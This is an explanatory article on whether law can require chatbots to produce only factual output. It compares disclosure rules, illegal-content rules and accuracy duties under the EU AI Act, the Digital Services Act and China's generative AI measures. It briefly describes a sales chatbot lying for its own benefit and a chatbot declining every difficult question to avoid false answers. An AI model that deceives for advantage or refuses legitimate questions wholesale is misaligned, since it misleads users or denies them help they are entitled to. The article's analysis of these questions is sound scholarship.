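# Can chatbots be required to produce only factual output? Disclosure rules, illegal-content rules and accuracy duties

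## What a rule requiring factual output would have to cover

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini make some false statements when they answer questions and carry out writing tasks. Most government rules for chatbots require providers either to tell people that a machine produced the text or to keep out content that is already illegal. A false answer can comply with both kinds of rule. Whether the law could also require factual output depends partly on what "factual" would mean, because much of what chatbots write is neither true nor false.

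### How a false answer comes about

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which its developer trains on a very large body of text to estimate which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next in any passage. To answer a question, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats this with the longer text until the answer is complete. If asked when two kingdoms signed a treaty, it produces a year because a year usually follows such a question. The year is often right because the correct year appears most often in the training text. The basic procedure doesn't include looking up the date, although many chatbots now add a search step.

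Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, and here truth competes with other aims. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell note in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024) that truthfulness is one of many measures of performance, alongside helpfulness and customer adoption. They also cite some evidence that raters find assertive answers more believable, though they think this needs more research.

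Some false answers are invented academic references. Li, Yi and Chen (2026) observe in *Accuracy paradox* that such a reference often names real scholars and a real journal, with a title that suits the topic. Only the combination is fictitious, so a checker who looked at each part alone might find nothing wrong. Other false answers copy human errors. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) mention in *Truthful AI* that GPT-3, an early language model, would repeat the superstition that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

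Such failures have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international expert report. But Li and colleagues argue that people check less as accuracy rises, so even an error rate of 0.1 or 0.2% is a serious problem for users in law or medicine.

### False statements, hallucinations and lies

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a language model presents as fact. Technical definitions are often wider than this and differ from one another, which would matter to anyone drafting a statute. *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, includes output that seems credible but is unfaithful to the material the user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved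 the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the regulator rejected the vaccine would be unfaithful to the article, whether or not it was true. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, also counts a statement as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it, even when it is true, so a chatbot that guessed correctly would break a rule based on that definition.

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Disinformation is false content that someone makes or spreads to deceive. A hallucinated date that a student copies into an essay is misinformation. Someone who knows the right date but posts the wrong one to mislead people is spreading disinformation.

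A lie ordinarily requires a speaker who does not believe what they are saying. It is unclear whether language models have beliefs, so Evans and colleagues define an AI lie as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. By this definition, a sales chatbot trained purely to close sales might lie, but a wrong treaty date that benefits nobody is false without being a lie.

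The same authors separate truthfulness from honesty. For every statement S,

- a truthful system satisfies: states(S) ⇒ S is true;
- an honest system satisfies: states(S) ⇒ the system believes S.

Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a standard, partly because it can be checked by comparing a statement with the world, without finding out what the system believes. They also worry that training that rewarded both honesty and some useful falsehood could lead a system to believe the falsehood. They acknowledge that a system that never states anything satisfies both standards perfectly. A provider could therefore comply with a bare ban on false answers by having its chatbot decline every difficult question.

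### Disclosure rules, legality rules and accuracy duties

A disclosure rule requires telling users something about the system or its output, typically that a machine wrote it. A legality rule prohibits content that another law forbids, such as defamation or incitement to violence. An accuracy duty concerns whether the system's output is true.

Accuracy duties can differ greatly in strength, and contract law already distinguishes duties in this way. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, a model set of rules for international commercial contracts, a party with a duty to achieve a specific result must achieve it, while a party with a duty of best efforts must do what a reasonable person of the same kind would do in the same circumstances (wording reproduced in UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article*). Lando (2004), in *Non-Performance (Breach) of Contracts*, links these duties to the French *obligation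 de résultat* and *obligation de moyens*, and notes that a debtor who owes a result carries the risk of failure. For example, a removal firm has to deliver the piano, whereas a surgeon has to operate competently but does not normally promise a cure.

Under a duty of result, a chatbot provider would be in breach after a single false answer, however carefully it had built the system. A duty of means requires the provider to take reasonable or effective measures, such as testing the model or connecting it to reliable sources, and the provider can comply even if some answers are false. Li and colleagues report that Belgium's data protection authority describes a duty of means when it tells organisations to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate.

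The UNIDROIT Principles also list factors for deciding which duty a contract contains. In UNILEX's text, these include the risk normally involved in achieving the result and the other party's ability to influence performance. The factors concern contracts, not statutes, but by analogy these two point towards a duty of means for a general chatbot, since errors are a normal risk of the technology and the user writes the prompt. They would point towards a duty of result for a narrow system that only reads train times from a timetable.

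Evans and colleagues think perfect truthfulness is impossible in practice, so they propose an intermediate standard. It forbids "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that were unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the day could feasibly have recognised as such. An evaluator would consider what information the system had and how well contemporary AI understands the topic, but not why the system made the statement. The test applies to each answer, as a duty of result does, but excuses errors that no existing system could have caught. The standard would become stricter as the technology improved.

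### A wrong date under a correct label

Suppose a student asks a chatbot when Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas. The chatbot confidently answers 1498, but the correct year is 1494. A clear label above the answer reads "AI-generated".

The provider has complied with the disclosure rule and the label is true, but it does little for the student because the same label appears above every answer the chatbot gives, right or wrong. Li (2023), in *Why the European AI Act transparency obligation is insufficient*, objected to the EU's draft law because users need to be able to tell true answers from made-up ones, as well as know that they are dealing with AI. A stricter disclosure rule could demand a warning about errors. Providers have long published such warnings, and Wachter and colleagues quote one that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places or facts".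 A standing warning has the same weakness as the label, since it doesn't show which answers are wrong.

The answer also passes the legality rule. Some countries criminalize a few historical falsehoods, as Germany does with Holocaust denial, but giving the wrong year for a fifteenth-century treaty is not defamation or incitement.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, classes errors like this date as factual inconsistencies, which contradict established knowledge and are the most common kind of hallucination. If the accuracy duty requires a correct result, the provider breaches it as soon as the chatbot outputs 1498. If the duty requires only reasonable measures, the wrong date doesn't settle whether the provider is in breach, and a regulator would have to examine how the provider built and tested the system. Under the negligence standard, the provider would probably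 lose, since the correct date is in any encyclopedia and other systems would be likely to get it right.

If the false sentence is about a living person, defamation law may apply, and so may European data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate. For example, the student might ask which living historians have written on the treaty, and the chatbot might name one and falsely add that they have a conviction for forgery. Li and colleagues recount a similar case, in which ChatGPT put an American law professor on a list of sexual harassers and cited a *Washington Post* report that did not exist.

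Suppose a chatbot gives a maximum daily dose for a painkiller that is twice the safe one. A user who takes that dose and falls ill may have a claim under negligence or defective product law, depending on the country. These laws require an injury, so a user who reads the packet first usually has no claim, even though the answer was just as false. Data protection law comes closer to imposing a duty of truth as such, but it covers only information about identifiable people.

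The student in the treaty case has suffered only what Wachter and colleagues call the harm of being misinformed. They attribute it to "careless speech", their term for confident, plausible output that contains inaccuracies, misleading references or bias.

### Which outputs can be factual at all

The wrong date, the false conviction and the wrong dose are all statements of fact, but people also use chatbots for much else. In its data on ChatGPT messages from September 2026, OpenAI sorts messages into asking (the user wants information or clarification), doing (the user wants the system to produce something or perform a task) and expressing (the user wants neither). A duty to be factual suits asking best. But a letter or a report can also contain facts, and an answer to a question can contain opinions, so the sorting has to be done statement by statement.

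| Kind of output | Example | What a checker could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | Spain and Portugal signed the treaty in 1494. | Records and reference works |
| Disputed finding | The treaty prevented a war between them. | Expert opinion, and how confident the wording is |
| Forecast | Archivists will probably find new papers on the negotiations within ten years. | Past frequency now, events later |
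| Opinion | The treaty was unjust. | Nothing, apart from any facts it relies on |
| Summary of a source | This article dates the treaty to 1498. | The source, even if the source is wrong |
| Fiction on request | A story in which the negotiations collapse. | Nothing |

Researchers who test factuality have had to decide which claims can be checked. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how hard machine-written misinformation is to verify, scores articles from 1 (pure opinion or unverifiable rhetoric) to 5 (dense with separately falsifiable assertions). *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on factuality in long answers, tests each claim and fails any that refers to "the war" without saying which war, expresses a subjective judgement, or speculates about the future without stating a condition.

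Evans and colleagues are more optimistic about evaluating forecasts. An evaluator can compare a system's prediction of the weather on a particular day next year with what is usual for that place and season. A single outcome will rarely show that a stated probability was wrong, but a long run of forecasts can, because events that the system gave a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. This match between confidence and success is called calibration. It can be measured only across many answers, so a duty applied to each answer separately would not cover it.

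For disputed findings, Evans and colleagues would have evaluators judge how confident the wording is. Stating flatly that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment would count as negligent, but it would be acceptable to say that it does not seem to do so in most places and that many people read the evidence differently. A chatbot could even suggest that the Earth is flat, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. The obvious risk is that providers would add too many caveats to every answer. Evans and colleagues expect users to find this irritating and choose other products, which is plausible but relies heavily on the market. They also concede that hedged wording may not protect some users from skilled deception, and suggest that a system might have to state the consensus view whenever it departs from it.

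Opinions can't be tested for truth, but the facts within them can. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, the best way to cook a steak is a matter of taste, but an answer has to refer to real cooking techniques.

A user who asks for a summary wants it to be faithful to the source. If a student uploads an article that wrongly dates an event to 1498, a faithful summary will repeat the mistake, and a rule requiring true output without exception would put the provider in breach for doing what the student asked. The chatbot could usefully add a note that the date is wrong, but correcting an article is a different task from summarising it.

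Fiction raises the question of what counts as an assertion. Anthropic, which develops Claude, distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones in its published principles for its models. An assertion is performative when both sides know it does not directly express the speaker's own view, as in role-play or a persuasive essay written on request. Claude may also explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes clear that it is answering within the practice of tarot. Someone can ask for an invented news report and then post it as real. Anthropic treats such requests as a matter of avoiding harm rather than of honesty, and a legislator might do the same, since it is the user who deceives people.

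Taken literally, a rule requiring "only factual output" would outlaw short stories and opinions as well as factual errors. A workable rule has to begin with only those statements that a system presents as fact and that somebody could check. Wachter and colleagues set the limits of that class by asking whether an average user would reasonably take the text as truthful, given its form. A factual claim made without any sign of doubt would normally qualify.

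The drafter must also choose between forbidding false statements and allowing only confirmed ones. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a project in which language models write encyclopedia articles from what they absorbed in training, suggests how large the difference could be. Its audit covered 20,092 claims on 2,010 subjects. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims confirmed as true fell from 94% to 56%, while the share found false stayed under 2%. For most of the rest, the available evidence was insufficient to decide. The paper concludes that the model did not assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects, but the audit cannot establish this, because an unconfirmed claim may still be false. On these figures, a ban on demonstrably false statements would affect less than 2% of claims, while a rule allowing only confirmed statements would remove 44% of the claims about the most obscure subjects.

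## The European Union: labels for AI content and rules against illegal content

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted on its version of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had published its draft in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so members of Parliament added duties for generative AI. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an official summary of the text, gives the result as 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Providers of systems like ChatGPT would have had to:

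- disclose that a machine generated the content;
- build in safeguards against illegal content;
- publish a detailed summary of the copyrighted works in their training data.

None of these duties requires a chatbot's output to be true, so a chatbot could meet all three and wrongly date the Treaty of Tordesillas to 1498. Parliament also wanted developers of the underlying models to reach appropriate levels of performance and predictability. This is a little closer to requiring accuracy, but a model can perform predictably and still repeat a common mistake.

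The disclosure duty grew into Article 50 of the final Act, adopted in 2024. The summary of training data became part of Article 53 and now covers all training content, whether or not it is under copyright. The general duty to guard against illegal output disappeared during negotiations with the member states and is not in the final Act. The European Parliament's *EU AI Act*, a public guide to the law, still lists "designing the model to prevent it from generating illegal content" among the requirements for generative AI.

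A narrower version came back in 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to prohibit systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It applies to the provider of a general image generator only if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. This is a duty of means, even though the material is among the most harmful that a generative system can produce, so a duty of result for errors such as wrong dates would be hard to reconcile with it.

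### Article 50, duty by duty

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The fullest explanation of it is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published less than two weeks earlier. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators are likely to use them as a starting point.

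The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a newspaper that writes articles with it is a deployer. Companies outside the EU have the same duties if people in the EU use their systems' output. Private individuals have no such duties, so a student does not have to label an essay written by a chatbot, and someone who makes a deep fake in a personal capacity does not have to label it when posting it on social media.

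| Paragraph | Who must act | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Providers of systems that interact with people | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious |
| 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect its origin | Standard editing, and output that does not substantially alter the input |
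| 50(3) | Deployers of systems that infer emotions or sort people by biometric data | Tell people that the system is operating | None beyond law enforcement |
| 50(4) | Deployers who make deep fakes, or who publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose visibly or audibly that the content is artificial | Text under human review and editorial responsibility; a lighter rule for art and satire |

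All four paragraphs also make some allowance for systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crime.

For an ordinary chatbot, the notice in Article 50(1) matters most. The European Commission accepts a banner, an opening message or a spoken announcement, but not a line in the terms and conditions, the bare word "assistant", or a remark that the system uses language models. The exception for obvious cases is narrow. A coding tool sold only to professional developers qualifies, but a chatbot open to the public does not, because some of its users will be children or people who know little about AI. ChatGPT therefore needs a notice even though most people who open it know it is an AI.

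One prominent notice before the first conversation, telling users that they are dealing with AI, is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders where users run a greater risk of being misled, such as in health advice, legal assistance and financial advice. False answers can also do serious damage in these fields, but the reminder only has to repeat that the user is dealing with AI and doesn't have to mention errors.

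Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI content in a form that software can detect. They can attach metadata (information stored alongside the content) or embed a watermark (a hidden pattern within it). They must also make a detection tool available. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, it generally requires two layers of marking, but only one for free-form text, which cannot carry metadata. About 190 organisations had signed the code by 31 July 2026. Signing helps a company demonstrate compliance but does not guarantee it. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing from another law firm, says that the code is not a safe harbour and that regulators can still investigate signatories. It adds that robust marking remains difficult,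 particularly for text.

The answer that gave the student the wrong date would probably not be marked as AI-generated. The code exempts text of fewer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) from watermarking, and most answers about the date of a treaty are shorter than that. If the chatbot replied with only "1498", Article 50(2) would not apply, because the European Commission excludes very short sequences of numbers or letters. A longer answer would carry a mark. If the student pasted it into an essay, the mark might let a teacher detect that a machine wrote the paragraph, but it would not show that the date was wrong.

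Article 50(4) is the only paragraph that refers to truth. It covers deep fakes, which the Act defines as artificial images, audio or video that resemble real people, events or places and that somebody could wrongly take to be "authentic or truthful". For the Commission, authenticity concerns where the content came from, and truthfulness concerns whether what it shows is factually correct. But the definition leaves out text. The deployer of a deep fake complies with the paragraph by labelling it, and nothing in Article 50 obliges anyone to correct it.

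The duty to label text applies only if the text is published, which means it must be open to a fairly large and indefinite number of readers. The duty covers a wide range of topics, including politics, public health, consumer safety and science. A newspaper that puts an AI summary of an article on its website has to label it. A news summary that a chatbot writes for the one user who requested it does not count as published, and the Commission lists this exact case among its exclusions. The duty therefore does not cover most of what people read from chatbots.

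A publisher can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text, or an editor has exercised control over it, and someone holds editorial responsibility for the publication. The European Commission says the review must at least include fact-checking. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and must examine the substance. Checking only the grammar or handing the review to another AI system is not enough. If the publisher uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies. For example, the Commission says a public safety warning that an official approves before release qualifies for the exception, but a self-published AI-generated book on climate change that nobody has reviewed does not.

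Under this part of the Act, a publisher can either check the facts or apply a label. Readers should be able to infer from a missing label that somebody competent has looked at the text, but the signal is weak because publishers may also label articles they have checked, and private individuals need not label anything. The exception also depends on whether the review took place, not on its result, so an editor who checks carefully but misses a wrong date can still publish without a label. This resembles a duty of means for accuracy, except that a publisher can avoid it by adding the words "AI-generated".

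Providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking output. Signatories of the code have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work with one another. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. National authorities enforce the rules together with the AI Office, a part of the Commission that supervises chatbots whose provider also built the underlying model. Under Article 50, a provider could be fined millions for omitting a notice that most of its users hardly need, but not for a chatbot's false answers.

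### What a label can tell the reader

The EU has presented labels as a remedy for false information from the start. Chan (2023) reported in *Europe calls for tech companies to fight disinformation by labeling AI-generated content* that Vera Jourova, then a vice-president of the European Commission, was urging platforms such as Google and Meta to label AI content for this reason. In its 2026 guidelines, the Commission likewise names misinformation among the risks that Article 50 should reduce, along with impersonation, deception, manipulation and fraud. It also says the chatbot notice should help people avoid relying too heavily on such systems and "calibrate their trust" in what they read.

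When people are deceived about where content came from, knowing its origin is enough to correct the false belief. A realistic video of a minister taking a bribe persuades people because they assume a camera recorded it. Once a label tells them the video is artificial, they no longer have evidence of a bribe. The same holds for an automated account that poses as a neighbour.

The AI notice does not help users spot a wrong date, because the same notice appears above right and wrong answers. To decide how much to trust a chatbot, users would need to know how often it is right, preferably on the kind of question they are asking. The notice contains no error rate. It might remind a few users that chatbots make things up, but only if they have already heard this.

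According to Recital 137 of the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, complying with the transparency duties does not make a system or its output lawful. The European Commission applies the same principle to platforms that receive complaints. If a user reports a labelled deep fake as a breach of trademark law, the platform should judge it under that law and give the label no weight. Nothing in the Act suggests that a label is evidence of truth either.

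### Do labels and warnings change what people believe?

Experiments have tested whether labels about origin and warnings about errors help in practice. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. In one of them, people rated the accuracy of true and false news headlines, written by humans or by AI, some of which carried an "AI-generated" label. The label lowered the ratings of both true and false headlines, even when a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

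The other experiment varied the explanation of "AI-generated" to find the reason for the distrust. Participants were distrustful largely because they assumed that AI had written the whole headline without human supervision. Under Article 50(4), that assumption would often be correct, because the label appears mainly on text that has had no proper review.

A label that makes readers slightly more doubtful of everything a chatbot says could still be useful if they trust it too much, because it would bring their average trust closer to the chatbot's average accuracy. But it would not help them tell which answers are wrong. If 95 of a chatbot's 100 answers are true, a label that makes people doubt all of them equally gives them a little protection against the five false ones and makes them less willing to believe the other 95.

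*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) found no such loss of confidence. In the study, 1,601 participants read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages shifted people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

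The two results may differ because a headline gives readers little to judge apart from its source, while a policy message contains arguments they can assess. Neither study tests this explanation. If it is correct, labels would have the least effect on how readers judge the long, fluent and well-argued answers that chatbots now produce.

Warnings about errors have done better in at least one test. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, gave 419 participants questions with answers that were genuine, slightly hallucinated or badly hallucinated. Some also saw a warning that the content might be inaccurate. The warning made people better at detecting hallucinations and had no significant effect on how truthful they found the genuine answers. This result is much closer to what the Commission means by calibrated trust.

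This is one fairly small experiment, and participants saw the warning while judging accuracy, which is not how people normally read. Someone who has seen the same sentence under every answer for a year may no longer notice it. The European Commission acknowledges this problem, which it calls "banner blindness", and advises providers to fit their notices to the context. Still, Article 50 requires providers to tell users that they are dealing with AI and leaves warnings about mistakes optional, although the evidence for those warnings is stronger.

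The experiments on origin labels also differ from the treaty case. A person reading a headline may not know that a machine wrote it, and can learn this from the label. Someone who has opened a chatbot and typed a question usually already knows that a machine is answering, so the notice in Article 50(1) probably changes even less for them.

### Where the AI Act does mention accuracy

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and maintain it throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the level, and the measure they used, in the instructions for use. High-risk systems include safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. They also include systems for certain sensitive purposes, such as selecting job applicants, grading students, assessing asylum claims and helping judges research the law.

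The article sets no percentage because the appropriate level of accuracy depends on the system's purpose. The meaning of accuracy also varies. For a system that sorts job applications, it means how often candidates are put in the right group. For a language model that summarises case law for a judge, it would be close to truthfulness, and an invented precedent would count against the system. The provider would breach the article if the system as a whole fell below an appropriate level, so one invented precedent would not automatically be a breach.

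These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. The European Parliament and Council therefore moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems with a sensitive purpose and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

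Article 15 mostly does not apply to a general chatbot, because whether a system is high-risk depends on the provider's intended purpose for it. The European Parliament tells the public that generative AI like ChatGPT will not be classified as high-risk. If a company builds a recruitment tool on the same model, that tool can be high-risk, and the company must then meet Article 15's accuracy requirement. Education is also on the list of sensitive areas, but the entries cover admission, grading, assessing a student's level and detecting cheating in exams, not answering a student's question about a treaty.

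Under Article 55, providers of the largest models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the amendments of 2026 did not postpone them. They are the part of the Act most likely to apply to the models behind well-known chatbots.

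A systemic risk is one that could affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that can spread at scale. Recital 110 gives the dissemination of false content as an example, so a provider might in principle have to deal with a model that misinforms people on a large scale. However, the July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models singles out chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and does not list ordinary factual errors. Millions of small errors could arguably add up to a risk for society, but a regulator would have to show their combined effect, and Article 55 would still require the provider only to assess and mitigate the risk.

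### The Digital Services Act

The other major EU law on online content is the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, which governs online platforms, search engines and other intermediaries. It defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU law or a member state's law, whatever the subject of that law. A national law counts only if it is compatible with EU law. Information can also be illegal because of an activity it relates to, such as the sale of a banned product.

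The definition creates no offences of its own, so a false statement is illegal under the DSA only when another law forbids it. The wrong treaty date is therefore lawful here too. A false claim that vitamin C cures colds is also lawful unless another law applies, such as the rules on misleading advertising when the claim appears in an advertisement for vitamin C. Because national laws differ, the same falsehood can be illegal in one member state and lawful in another.

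A platform has to process complaints about illegal content, but this procedure does not require it to remove a statement simply because it is false. The EU could change this by adding falsehood to the definition of illegal content or by passing a separate law against false statements. Every platform would then have to decide whether a post was true whenever a user complained about it.

The DSA does cover some lawful falsehoods through its rules for very large platforms and search engines, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has formally designated. Under Articles 34 and 35, these services must assess the systemic risks they create and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The risks include harm to public health, civic debate and elections, and false content can contribute to these even if it is legal.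 The Commission expects the marks required by the AI Act to help services meet these duties, because a platform that can detect AI content can label it or examine its effects. The DSA lists prominent marking of deep fakes as one possible measure.

If a search engine's AI summaries gave voters in several countries the wrong polling day, they would create a risk to elections even though no law might prohibit the statement. The company would have to show how it had tried to prevent such errors, but not guarantee that none occurred. This duty applies to the service as a whole, so an isolated mistake about the fifteenth century would not trigger it.

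How far these rules cover a chatbot depends on what kind of service it is part of. The DSA's categories come from a time when users supplied the content and companies stored or transmitted it. A hosting service stores information that its users provide, and an online platform also spreads that information to the public. A chatbot generates the answer itself and shows it to one person, so it fits neither description well.

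The law is clearer for AI inside a service that the Commission has already designated, such as the AI summaries in Google Search or the chatbot Grok on the social network X. In the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council gave the Commission the power to supervise such systems under the AI Act as well. Assessment of these systems starts with the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits. The amendments treat an AI system that itself qualifies as a very large platform or search engine in the same way, so lawmakers evidently expected that a chatbot could qualify.

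A stand-alone chatbot fits most plausibly into the search engine category. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites with a query on any subject and that returns results in any format. A chatbot that looks up web pages and summarizes them arguably meets this definition. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025, well over twice the threshold. A service that passes the threshold comes under the rules only once the Commission designates it.

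Designating ChatGPT as a search engine could also leave some of its answers outside the systemic-risk rules. ChatGPT answers many questions from its training alone, without searching the web, and it is doubtful whether such an answer counts as a search result. The answer to the student's question about the treaty might therefore be covered if ChatGPT ran a web search, but not if it relied on training alone. Users have no particular reason to care about this difference, and the answer produced without a search may well be less reliable.

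## China: a draft rule that output be "true and accurate", and what replaced it

China has come closer than the EU to requiring chatbots to produce only factual output. On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates and censors the Chinese internet, published draft rules requiring generative AI output to be "true and accurate". The final rules, published three months later, required providers only to take measures to improve accuracy.

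### The draft of April 2023

Article 4 of the draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", according to the English version in AGORA, a database of AI policies (*Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, 2023). The article also banned "false information", along with subversion of state power, terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity. It required providers to take measures against generating false information, but these measures would not have excused a false answer. Because accuracy was a duty of result, a single wrong date for the Treaty of Tordesillas would have put the provider in breach.

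The draft applied to text, images, audio, video and code, and it made no exception for fiction or opinion. The CAC presumably did not mean to ban fiction, but the wording left officials to decide which untrue content to pursue.

Article 7 similarly required providers to be able to ensure that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse.

A user who received a false answer could report it to the authorities. The provider then had to filter out such content and, within three months, retrain the model or find another way to stop it recurring. Regulators could fine a provider between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000) and suspend its service, but only if it refused to correct the problem or the circumstances were serious. For a large company, retraining would have been a heavier burden than the fine. A popular chatbot makes many mistakes, and each one discovered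 would have started another three-month deadline.

The CAC accepted comments until 10 May. Sun and Zeng's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* attributes several of the later changes to feedback from legal experts, research institutes linked to the industry ministry, and companies including Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and Megvii. Chinese AI experts wanted major revisions to the clauses on training data, according to *China's censors back down on generative AI*, an analysis by MERICS, a German research institute on China. Developers train large models on billions of pieces of data, much of it from the open internet. Guaranteeing that all of it was true would have been an enormous task, and Sun and Zeng consider it practically impossible.

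The same objection is stronger for output, because a developer could in principle check a fixed set of training data before using it, but cannot check the answers to questions that nobody has asked yet.

### From "true and accurate" to "effective measures"

The CAC and six other government bodies issued the final rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. MERICS counts them among the most heavily amended rules in the CAC's history.

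| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take "effective measures" to improve its accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take "effective measures" to make it more so |
| Banned falsehoods | "False information" | Information that is misleading and harmful |
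| Stopping a repeat | Within three months | No fixed deadline |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None in the Measures, though other laws may allow them |

For both output and training data, the CAC replaced a duty to achieve a result with a duty to take steps toward it. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* (2023) describes this as a change from outcome-based requirements to a process-based standard, and Sun and Zeng describe it similarly. A provider is no longer in breach just because its chatbot gives a wrong date, but it is still in breach if it does nothing about accuracy.

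The Interim Measures also narrowed the draft's ban on false statements to those that are harmful. A wrong date for a fifteenth-century treaty, which the draft would have forbidden, is unlikely to be harmful enough to fall under the new ban.

To enforce a duty of means, a regulator has to know how the provider built its system. Under Article 19, providers must cooperate with inspections and explain the sources, scale and types of their training data, their rules for labelling it and how their algorithms work. Sun and Zeng note that the final rules also require companies to supply the data and algorithms themselves, whereas the draft asked only for descriptions.

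The Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public, so a hospital that uses a language model internally for diagnosis has no accuracy duty under them, although the model's errors could do more damage than a public chatbot's. Library of Congress' *China*, a summary of the final text, confirms that the exclusion for non-public work covers both developing and using the technology.

The CAC called the measures "interim", but they were still in force more than three years later. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a September report by the state news agency Xinhua, listed them as part of the regulatory framework, along with labelling rules that took effect in September 2025. China's highest court noted in September 2026 that the country had no dedicated AI law. As of December 2026, the CAC does not appear to have amended the accuracy clause.

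### How the national safety standard treats accuracy

The Interim Measures do not define "effective measures". A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, provides some detail. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is a full translation. The standard is recommended rather than compulsory, as the "T" indicates, but it supports the registration and testing of chatbots that could influence public opinion. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the organisations that helped draft it.

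The standard requires technical measures to reduce errors and bring output closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", but it does not specify the measures or set an acceptable error rate. It does set a threshold for forbidden content, requiring at least 90% of sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks, which include inciting subversion, harming the national image, discrimination, defamation and spreading false and harmful information.

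The standard's suggested tests differ just as much:

| Requirement | How an assessor checks it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| No forbidden content | At least 1,000 test questions judged by people, and at least 1,000 judged by software | 90% of answers acceptable |
| Refusing questions that call for refusal | At least 300 test questions | At least 95% refused |
| Answering questions that do not | At least 300 test questions | At most 5% refused |
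| Accuracy | A review of the provider's rules and technical documents | The documents contain accuracy requirements and measures |

No one has to check the chatbot's answers to factual questions against a reference work. A general chatbot that got every treaty date wrong could pass if its documents described measures to improve accuracy. The limit on refusals does at least stop a provider from avoiding errors through blanket refusals.

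The standard is also more lenient about inaccuracies in training data. People who prepare example answers for training must follow rules that promote accuracy, and the provider must check a sample of each batch. The provider has the batch redone if the sample contains inaccurate content, but must discard it if the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" content.

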